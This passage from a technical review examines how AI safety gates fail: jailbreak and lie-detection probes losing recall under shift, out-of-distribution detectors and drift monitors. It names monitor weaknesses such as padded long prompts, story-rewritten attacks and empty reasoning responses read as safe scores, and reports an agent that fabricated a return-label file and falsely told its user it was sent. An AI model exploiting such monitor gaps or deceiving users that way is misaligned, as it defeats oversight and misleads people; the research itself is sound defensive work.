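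The 82% is partly due to chance, though. A MultiMax probe with fewer heads flagged only 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and results for max-pooling designs varied a lot between random starting points. The control set had no long prompts, so the researchers couldn't use it to rule out a version that happened to do badly on them.

### What better designs recovered

The rolling-window probe is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. Code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute an attack that fills one window, and a single odd token is less likely to trigger the gate because it is averaged with its neighbours. This design cut misses on long attacks from 88% to 3%, even though its training and control data contained no long inputs.

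The AlphaEvolve probe did about as well. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Its probe uses both the highest and the lowest values across the prompt. However, the search used some long inputs to choose between designs, so the probe's result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle a kind of input its designers never considered.

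The direct solution is to train on long inputs. This reduced the attention probe's miss rate from 88% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

None of this solved the other kinds of shift. The rolling-window probe missed 2.4% of the public jailbreaks but 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories. An early AlphaEvolve probe missed 42% of the public jailbreaks and 28% of the rewritten attacks, so the better choice depends on which attacks the operator expects. The linear probe with a moving average missed 5% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

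The weight given to misses also matters. Kramár and colleagues first set it to 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing how many attacks got through. With the original weight, the rolling-window probe flagged only 0.2% of harmless short prompts, but it missed 17% of short attacks, 39% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of rewritten attacks. Average error can also be misleading. Under the same weighting, the ordinary attention probe ranked third in the whole comparison by weighted test error, but it missed 92% of long attacks.

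### Lie detectors that rank well and flag nothing

Lie-detection probes have a similar problem, and research on them helps distinguish a badly placed threshold from a weak detector. Liars' Bench is a public collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. Its standard threshold flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

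Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, summarize the benchmark's results and add their own. Researchers usually train lie probes on pairs of statements, one made under an instruction to be honest and the other under an instruction to lie. At the standard threshold, the balanced accuracy of these probes was near chance on most of the seven datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the gate lets through, so a gate that flags nothing scores 50%, the same as guessing.

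The hardest dataset consists of hazardous questions, such as those about weapons, that a model has been shown to be able to answer. The model usually lies by denying that it knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and it usually scored lies in this dataset above honest answers (AUROC 0.936). But at the standard threshold, which was set on answers to ordinary instructions, it flagged none of the 139 lies. Its balanced accuracy was 50%, so it flagged practically none of the honest answers either.

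The threshold seems wrong, but it is also doubtful that the probe itself is good. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, as were 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flagged every denial, without reading any activations, would catch 90% of the lies and have an AUROC of 0.916, but it would also flag 6.75% of the honest answers. To flag only 1% of the honest answers, the rule would have to flag about one denial in seven at random, and it would then catch only 13% of the lies.

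The probe does pick up something besides this, since its AUROC was 0.779 among answers that all read "I do not know the answer". The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so even this result might partly reflect the topic.

### A misplaced threshold or a weak detector

We can separate the two explanations by setting a new threshold on each dataset's own honest answers and measuring how much recall recovers. Al Zami and colleagues did this for several detectors. The table gives averages over five datasets for Llama-3.3-70B.

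| Detector | Lies caught at the Alpaca threshold | Honest answers flagged there | Lies caught when 1% of honest answers are flagged | Lies caught at 5% | Lies caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed lies | 28% | 3% | 32% | 53% | 66% |
| Role-play direction | 41% | 3% | 47% | 68% | 77% |
| Knowledge direction | 34% | 23% | 21% | 42% | 56% |
| Role-play and knowledge combined | 47% | 7% | 38% | 63% | 73% |

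The role-play direction is the difference between the model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The knowledge direction compares questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer.

The Alpaca threshold was somewhat misplaced for the first two detectors, which caught more lies and flagged fewer honest answers when it was reset on each dataset. But the gain was only four to six points, and they still missed more than half of the lies. The knowledge direction caught fewer lies after the reset, because much of its recall had come from a threshold that also flagged nearly a quarter of the honest answers. Tehabsim and colleagues' jailbreak detectors mostly lost recall after a reset for the same reason.

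The detectors did even worse on some other models. With thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the best detector caught 43% of lies on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen. At that cutoff, the misses are mainly due to weak detectors.

This test is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't necessarily give an operator a better gate. Using a separate threshold for each dataset requires knowing which dataset a new item resembles, and real traffic isn't labeled that way. The average also combines very different failures. On a dataset about insider trading, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.338, meaning it usually scored honest answers higher than lies, and moving the threshold wouldn't fix that.

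Better training data can improve the probe's ranking without making the gate much more accurate. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the probe on 3,285 of Llama's own labelled answers, about half of them lies, its average AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.878, but its balanced accuracy at the standard threshold rose only from 62.6% to 63.0%.

An operator can also fix recall and let the false positive rate vary. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used lie detectors to decide which model responses should go to an expensive, more reliable evaluator during training. They chose thresholds that caught between 60% and 99% of lies. When the detector's training data didn't match the task, false positive rates could rise to impractical levels. When a detector transfers badly, the choice of which rate to fix only determines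 whether the failure appears as misses or as false positives.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Instructed lies are easy to collect, since a researcher can tell a model to lie. Operators worry mostly about lies the model tells for its own reasons, and there is some evidence that these are harder to catch.

Liars' Bench trained its own probe on instructed lies, using an earlier layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The probe had AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00 on the three datasets in which the prompt encourages lying, but 0.41 and 0.12, both worse than chance, on the two in which the model lies about hazardous subjects without encouragement.

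This split between prompted and unprompted lies doesn't hold when the probe reads the middle layer. AUROC then rises to 0.936 on denials of hazardous knowledge and falls to 0.338 on insider trading, where the prompt does encourage lying. With only five datasets, subject matter and wording could easily explain as much of the variation in AUROC as whether the prompt encouraged the lie.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied deception during ordinary office and shopping tasks. In one task, a user asked an agent to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another, with no instruction to lie, wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

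The researchers trained probes on transcripts like these and tested them on real runs by Gemini models. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs (19%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. Small changes in the threshold therefore greatly affect how many deceptive runs the probe catches, although with only 37 runs, the true catch rate at the 1% threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 35%.

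These probes were also trained on examples of uninstructed deception, so training on instructed lies can't fully explain the poor recall at 1%. They read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts, so the result is evidence about detecting deception from transcripts. A probe on the activations of the agent that lied might do better or worse.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

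Classifiers that detect jailbreaks and other prompt attacks are usually trained on a mixture of public datasets and tested on examples held back from each. Many of these datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier can do well on the test by learning to recognize which dataset a prompt came from.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a linear probe classifier on every dataset except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The benchmark has 105,000 prompts from 18 sources, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, and malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents that an agent reads.

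A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. For individual datasets with official test splits, leaving the dataset out of training reduced accuracy by 1 to 25 points.

The pooled AUROC combines scores from a different classifier for each left-out dataset, and the scales of those scores may differ. This might lower the AUROC even if every classifier ranked its own dataset well, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to worse ranking. However, a mismatch in scale is also a problem for a gate that applies a single threshold to all inputs.

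Other results support the idea that the probes were learning about the source. Fomin trained a classifier to identify each prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. He also broke the activations down into more interpretable features and checked how much each feature's weight changed when a dataset was left out. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features depended on particular datasets. Some features were signs of a source, such as email formatting. Others appeared in many datasets but indicated harm only because of which datasets were in the mixture. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identified datasets didn't close the gap.

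An overall score can also hide large changes on individual datasets. Moving the probe from the last token of the user's message to the last token of the prompt template raised accuracy from 43% to 65% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of attacks on an email assistant. Choosing the position using only one of these datasets would therefore have made the gate much less accurate on the other.

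Ready-made guard models also struggled with unfamiliar attacks. The conference abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that the guard models PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, along with a language model prompted to act as a judge, detected only 7% to 37% of indirect attacks on agents. These attacks arrive in material the agent reads, rather than in the user's request. The probes did better than all three when false positive rates were matched on harmless prompts, though they also had trouble with new datasets.

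Any team with several sources of harmful examples can test on a left-out dataset with little effort. This tests the gate only if the team also sets the threshold without that dataset and reports recall at that threshold.

### Misses caused by the detector's own scores

A gate can also start missing harm because its scores change, even if the harmful items stay the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for toxic comments on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They froze the classifier and disturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update. Its AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of the resulting errors, so an operator who sent only uncertain cases for review would have missed most of these errors.

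However, the drift was artificial. Sahoo and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings or moved and rotated them, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The noise may also have been much larger than they suggest. They describe the amount that caused the collapse as a rotation of about 1 degree, but by their formula, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6. That would turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees.

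The real updates in Shire and Kim's tests and in Duan's generally reduced AUROC much less than the noise did. The noise experiment shows that a broken classifier can remain confident, but it doesn't measure how often an update will break one.

Gates that use a reasoning model as the detector can also fail when the model runs out of tokens. Operators usually limit how many tokens the model can produce, and the hidden reasoning it writes before giving a score counts toward that limit. If it reaches the limit while still reasoning, it returns an empty response, which Leong found that software can read as a default score. If the default is low, the gate lets the item through as though the model had judged it safe.

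With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned 0 valid scores out of 100. Harmful inputs needed a higher limit than harmless ones. For half of its scores to be valid, o3 needed 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with an attack suffix. At a limit of 80, it would return valid scores for most of the harmless prompts but no valid scores for most of the attacks. An operator who tested the limit only on harmless prompts could easily think it was high enough.

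Leong measured this difference only on o3, and the harmful prompts were also longer and contained odd text, so harmfulness may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the software should treat an empty response as an error and block the item or send it for another check. The operator should also count empty responses separately when measuring recall, because raising the token limit might fix misses that changing the threshold can't.

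### Little evidence from gates in use

Almost all of these studies create a shift by swapping one dataset for another. This is the only practical way to measure recall precisely, because researchers know which items are harmful. But the datasets are fixed, while people trying to get past a real gate can keep changing their requests until one works. Even the long attacks on Gemini were short attacks that researchers had padded with code.

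Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google now uses to protect Gemini, but they report miss rates only from test sets. Very little public research measures a deployed gate's misses over time. We know that recall can collapse when the harmful cases change, but we have little idea how often this happens in deployment or how long it usually takes anyone to notice.

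## Flagging inputs unlike the control set

Operators can't list in advance every kind of traffic that will reach a gate, but they can add a second detector that compares each new item with familiar examples and flags any that look too different. Researchers call this **out-of-distribution (OOD) detection**. In a gate, it is used to check whether the threshold is valid for that item.

Some inputs unlike the control set are easy to flag. The control set for the Gemini probes contained only short prompts, so a length limit would have flagged every 900,000-token prompt that later caused problems. An attack rewritten as a story is much harder to flag because many harmless users also write stories.

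### Four unfamiliarity scores

Researchers developed most of these scores for neural networks that classify images. For an image x, the network gives each class c a number f_c(x), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_c(x) that add up to 1.

**Maximum softmax probability** is the simplest. The unfamiliarity score is

1 − max_c p_c(x),

which is high when the network isn't confident in any class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticize the whole approach but note that this score still competes with far more elaborate ones. It is a poor fit for a gate, though, because a gate usually has only two classes. If the gate gives an item probability p of being harmful, the unfamiliarity score is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which adds nothing to the gate's own score. A harmful item that the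 gate confidently calls harmless would look perfectly familiar.

**Energy**, which *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed for this purpose, is

E(x) = −T × log Σ exp(f_c(x) / T),

where T is a scaling constant called the temperature. Higher energy means less familiar. Logits of 6 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 1 and −3 (98.2% and 1.8%), because the softmax depends only on the difference. With T = 1 the energies are −6.02 and −1.02, so the second item counts as less familiar.

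**Mahalanobis distance** uses the network's features z, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) builds its score on

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average for class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With one feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations to the nearest class average. Allowing for the spread can matter a lot. When Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, plain distance from the safe average had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944.

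**Nearest-neighbour distance** is

‖z − z_(k)‖,

where z_(k) is the k-th closest reference item and all features are scaled to length 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) chose it because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. An operator can also use the control set itself as the reference. This suits a gate, because an item can resemble the detector's training data and still have nothing like it in the control set.

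### A second threshold with the same weakness

The OOD detector also needs a threshold. Researchers usually set it to accept 95% of familiar items and then report **FPR95**, the share of unfamiliar items that it also accepts. The name is confusing because "positive" here means "familiar". In the terms used for gates, FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false positive rate, so an FPR95 of 60% means the detector flags 40% of unfamiliar items.

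Some papers reverse the measure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar items and defines FPR95 as the share of familiar items flagged. The two versions agree if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose familiar scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Accepting 95% of familiar items lets through 25% of unfamiliar ones, while catching 95% of unfamiliar items flags 61% of familiar ones. An operator who has no unfamiliar examples yet can only set the threshold on familiar ones.

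The flagging threshold is also set on a control set, so it has the same sampling error. If ten of 200 familiar examples lie above it, the true flag rate will usually be between about 3% and 8%. Shift is harder to judge than it is for an ordinary gate, because the flag rate alone doesn't show whether extra flags are useful. They are what the operator wanted if the gate's threshold no longer applies to the new traffic, but a nuisance if the gate handles that traffic well.

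*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes a method that needs no control set because it chooses a new threshold for each batch of live traffic. It uses Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups so that the variation within each group is as small as possible. This makes sense if every batch contains plenty of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But if a batch contains only familiar inputs and their scores follow a bell curve, the best split is in the middle, and the detector flags half the batch.

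### Near and far shift

Benchmarks distinguish near shifts, where the unfamiliar items resemble the familiar ones, from far shifts, where they are obviously different. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a method built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its FPR95 figures are the share of unfamiliar images the method accepts.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Shift | FPR95 | AUROC |
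|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | Near | 60.9% | 0.842 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | Far | 18.2% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 60.1% | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Far | 0.01% | 0.9997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 37.3% | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Far | 0.00% | 1.000 |

Telling digits from photographs is a solved problem, but the detector still accepts most of the unfamiliar images in two of the three near tests. Progress on one kind of shift doesn't guarantee progress on the other. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a score that greatly improved detection on far sets, especially Textures, but consistently worsened it on a near set called SSB-hard. Far shifts aren't always easier to detect. For the plain softmax score on CIFAR-100, *AOE* (2026) gives an average FPR95 of 54.8%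 on near sets and 58.7% on far ones.

Small changes to familiar kinds of image are even harder to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that detectors with no labelled examples of the shift were close to chance on mild changes, and most had an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.76 on larger ones. A test on a stream of traffic can add up small differences across many items, but a detector that scores each item separately can't.

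There is less evidence on text, and it isn't encouraging. Li and colleagues tested scores based on the uncertainty of a language model that judges with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. At the usual threshold, the scores accepted more than 92% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, poses the same task, so accepting its examples may do no harm.

### Detectors that learn only from safe text

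Some researchers go further and use unfamiliarity itself as the gate. Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, learns what safe prompts look like and flags any large deviation as a possible threat. This approach requires no examples of harmful prompts, but it assumes that safe prompts fill a compact region of "typical" text and that harmful ones fall outside it.

T3 embeds about 40,000 reference prompts from three public instruction sets with three embedding models. Under each model, it draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour, and records whether a new item falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it. It then draws a ball around the new item, reaching its k-th nearest neighbour in the test batch, and records whether any reference prompts fall inside and what share of them do. These four measurements under each of the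 three models give twelve numbers per item. A standard density model or a one-class classifier, fitted only to safe data, turns them into a score.

The table shows how much safe text T3 flagged with the one-class classifier when its threshold caught 95% of the harmful text in each benchmark.

| Harmful text | Safe text flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0% | 0.994 |
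| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 0.968 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 0.958 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 0.862 |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 0.810 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 68.0% | 0.759 |
| BeaverTails | 87.6% | 0.608 |

T3 does very well on abusive comments and badly on most sets of harmful requests, as we should expect from a detector of unusual text. A tweet looks nothing like an instruction to a chatbot, whether or not it is offensive. The safe text in these tests always came from the instruction sets, never from the same source as the harmful text, so some of T3's success may come from recognizing tweets. T3's results in more than a dozen languages have the same problem. Its AUROC hardly varied between languages, but the safe comparison text came from a corpus that Ganguly and colleagues describe as English, so the test doesn't measure how many harmless Japanese prompts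 T3 would flag.

The makeup of the batch may also make harmful prompts easier to detect. In a benchmark, a harmful prompt's nearest neighbours in the batch are often other harmful prompts, so its ball is small and contains no safe reference prompts. A lone harmful prompt in ordinary traffic would have a larger ball and could look more familiar. Also, no operator could have set the thresholds in advance, because they come from each benchmark's own harmful examples.

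Chen and colleagues' local-sparsity detector uses a model's activations instead of its text. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, converts the activations for each response into 16,384 features, most of them inactive. The simpler version groups safe responses into clusters, keeps the features that are most often active, and scores a new response by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. This assumes that similar safe responses share a small set of active features and that unsafe ones depart from the pattern.

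The two versions had average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909 over the five larger models. An ordinary density model averaged 0.903 and Mahalanobis distance 0.893, so the sparse features added little on average. As with T3, the headline recall figures use thresholds set on the test data, here at a 5% false positive rate.

Chen and colleagues then set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe responses and tried it on two new harmless sources, a sentence-completion test and ordinary conversations with an assistant. The last two columns of the table show the results after a repair that used some labelled data.

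| Model | New harmless items flagged | Harmful items flagged | New harmless, after repair | Harmful, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 73.0% | 5.1% | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 12.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 77.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

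Before the repair, the detector flagged new harmless items more often than harmful ones on five of the six models. Recall is much lower in this test than in the main results, probably because the main results weight three categories of harm equally, while this test pools all the harmful items, so the largest category counts most.

A single threshold also fell at very different points among the safe scores for different kinds of familiar text. On Llama-3, it was above every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters with enough data to judge, and below the median safe score in seven. The fix gives each cluster its own scale and offset. Chen and colleagues fitted these using 1% of the harmful items and 1% of the new harmless ones.

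The gain is impressive, but 1% of the harmful items is about 3,100 labelled examples, far more than most operators have. The labelled items also came from the same sources as the test, so the repair may not help with a new source. About ten labelled harmful examples raised the AUROC across the six models from between 0.27 and 0.75 to between 0.73 and 0.89. A supervised probe given the same repair caught 80% to 95% of harmful items and flagged 2% to 7% of the new harmless ones, so operators who have the labels have much less reason to use a detector that learns from safe text alone. Chen and colleagues themselves advise against using such detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

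### Unfamiliar, uncertain and harmful

Li and colleagues argue that the standard scores measure the wrong thing, because a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its classes. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs. A gate trained on direct requests may likewise have no feature that marks a request as part of a story.

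Uncertainty scores can also wrongly flag familiar inputs. Photographs containing several objects make a classifier unsure even when they come from its training distribution, and uncertainty scores separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Using only the features that best distinguish a particular unfamiliar dataset raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, but choosing them requires already having that dataset, and features chosen for one dataset did worse on others.

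Even a perfect unfamiliarity score wouldn't find all of a gate's mistakes. In the bell-curve example, the gate misses 25% of harmful items even when nothing has shifted. Those items are familiar, so an OOD detector would have no basis for flagging them.

### Why no detector works against everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no detector can beat chance against every possible unfamiliar distribution. A detector reduces each item to a score. Suppose ten equally common prompts all get the same score. If one becomes ten times as common and the other nine disappear, the traffic changes but the distribution of scores doesn't. If this happened at every score, the detector would flag the same share of the new traffic as of the old. At a 5% false positive rate, it would catch 5% of the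 new items, no better than flagging at random. The same is true of prompts the detector has never seen, if they get the same scores in the same proportions.

A better model of familiar data doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar items follow a bell curve with mean 0 and unfamiliar items follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Flagging items that are improbable under the true familiar curve means flagging both tails, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only high values gives 0.921, but the operator has to know which side the unfamiliar items are on to choose that rule.

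Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, that a learner isn't guaranteed to approach the best available rule, however many familiar examples it has, if the same prompt can come from both familiar and unfamiliar traffic. If the two sources are equally likely to produce a prompt, accepting it is right when 1% of traffic is unfamiliar and wrong when 90% is. Familiar examples carry no information about that percentage, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

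Fang and colleagues prove that learners of limited flexibility, including ordinary neural networks, can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar items don't overlap, because the unfamiliar items could be in any gap the familiar examples leave.

Under stronger assumptions, a detector can learn to flag unfamiliar items. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, learning succeeds exactly when a single rule can be nearly optimal for familiar items and for every allowed kind of unfamiliar item at once. Fang and colleagues conclude that this is achievable for images that clearly differ in both content and style, which fits the good benchmark results on far shifts. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turn several of the negative results into positive ones by using a weaker, "non-uniform" definition of learning.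 That definition is less useful to an operator who needs to know how many examples are enough.

Safe data alone can't test whether harmful items always look different from harmless ones. That assumption would help a safety gate, but attackers try to make it false. Chen and colleagues' theorem has this limit. It bounds how far their detector's decisions on safe items differ from those of an ideal version, but they say that whether the ideal version separates safe from unsafe items also depends on the unsafe data.

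### The cost of reviewing everything unfamiliar

The two-bell-curve gate raises about 10,700 flags a day when it screens a million items a day at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose 10% of harmless traffic is now of an unfamiliar kind and a perfect OOD detector sends all of it to human review. That adds 99,900 items a day, about nine times the gate's own flags. At a minute per item, reviewing the gate's flags would take 22 people working eight-hour days, and reviewing the unfamiliar items would take another 208.

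Those 208 people would find few harmful items. The gate misses about 250 a day. If all of them were unfamiliar and went to review, about 1 in 400 of the extra items would be harmful, compared with 1 in 14 of the items the gate flags. If missed items were no more likely to be unfamiliar than the rest of the traffic, reviewers would find about 25 a day.

A real detector would also make errors. The CLIP method had an FPR95 of about 60% on two of its near shifts. At that rate, with the usual threshold, a detector would flag about 40,000 of the unfamiliar harmless items and 45,000 familiar ones a day. More than half of the extra reviews would go to traffic the control set already covers, while about 60,000 unfamiliar items a day would pass unflagged.

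## Watching the score stream for drift without labels

A drift monitor is meant to detect changes that are tiny in each item but shared by thousands of items, which an out-of-distribution detector can overlook. The operator saves a reference sample of scores from a period when the gate worked well, and the monitor keeps comparing recent scores with it. This takes little work because nobody has to label anything. Without labels, though, the monitor can detect only that the scores have changed, not whether the gate's decisions have become better or worse.

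### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic** compares the reference with a sliding window of the latest scores. For every value x, take the share of each sample that scores at or below x. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|.

If 60% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 35% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. The monitor has its own threshold and raises an alarm when D exceeds it. Scores that have left the window no longer count.

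When the bell curve of harmless scores moves up by half a standard deviation, the true gap is 0.197. With 100 scores in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 about one time in twenty, so a single window of that size is barely enough to detect a shift that more than triples the false positive rate. With 1,000 scores in each sample, the gap that chance exceeds one time in twenty drops to about 0.06, and the shift is obvious.

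**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** works on embeddings, so it can detect a change in the text that leaves the scores alone. It measures the similarity of two items x and y as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for distant ones, and computes

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two.

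If the samples come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel out, apart from sampling error. The monitor raises an alarm when the result is larger than nearly all the values it gets by randomly splitting the reference items into two groups.

**CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, has no window. It adds up how far each score lies above normal, minus a small allowance k, and never goes below zero:

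S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k),

where z_t is the score in standard deviations above the reference average. Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds at 10. If the average score rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 per item and reaches 10 after about 20 items. Small excesses that would never stand out in a single window can accumulate over hundreds of items. This version catches only rising scores, so an operator who also worries about falling ones needs a second sum in the other direction.

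### Testing thousands of times

A test with a 5% false alarm rate is fine to run once, but running it on 14 separate windows gives an even chance of at least one false alarm. Testing every 100 items in a stream of a million items a day would produce about 500 false alarms a day.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an ordinary confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the chance that it had failed at some point soon passed 10%. They also tried dividing the 10% among all future tests, with smaller shares for later ones. This limits the overall chance of failure to 10%, but it makes each test so strict that the monitor is slow to detect real changes.

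The operator can instead set the alarm threshold by simulation. They run the monitor on many streams of harmless traffic, record the highest value of D in each, and choose a threshold above nearly all of those maxima. In one test with windows of 100, Leong got a threshold of 0.292 this way, far above the 0.19 that would be enough for a single comparison.

Test martingales come with a proof instead. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next item will look unusual. The monitor computes a conformal p-value, p, for each item and multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 1.49, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the average factor is 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain.

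Ville's inequality then guarantees that an alarm set to go off when the money reaches $100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the game runs and however often anyone looks. Twelve items in a row with p-values of 0.01 would trigger it. Practical versions spread the money over several bets because nobody knows in advance which way the scores will move.

A guarantee on false alarms that covers all future time slows detection, so Prinster and colleagues also use a weaker guarantee that false alarms will be at least c items apart on average. They set c to 20,000 in their tests. At that setting, a gate that handles a million items a day could average up to 50 false alarms daily.

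### Eight hundred simulated streams

Leong tested a KS monitor on the scores of four safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and the two smaller models based on DeBERTa. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched abruptly to 300 prompts of one of five new kinds. Leong ran every combination of classifier, prompt kind and window size (100 or 200 scores) with 20 random seeds, for 800 runs.

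Leong used the first 100 or 200 scores of each stream as the frozen reference and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of the maxima from 50 harmless streams. Leong also paired every run with a control stream of 500 harmless prompts in which nothing changed.

In 694 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on the control. With windows of 100, the average delay was 39.7 items, so about 40 of the 100 scores in the window came from after the switch when the alarm was raised. The table gives the average delay for both window sizes together.

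| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long wrapped prompts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Attack suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The other 106 runs had false alarms rather than missed shifts. All 800 shifted streams eventually raised an alarm, but in 68 runs it came before the switch, and in 45 the control raised one too (7 runs had both problems). The false alarm rate on the controls ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. If those rates held for every 500 items, a gate that handles a million items a day would have 40 to 190 false alarms daily. The measured rates may be slightly too low, because one of the 50 streams used to set each threshold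 contained the same prompts as the controls.

The switch was also far more drastic than most real ones. Traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in one step, which any working classifier's scores should reflect. The long wrapped prompts are the exception, because Leong's software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless wrapper text in 200 of the 300. The monitor still detected the wrapped prompts about as quickly as the rest, so a fast alarm is weak evidence that the new traffic is dangerous.

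### Smaller changes and messier traffic

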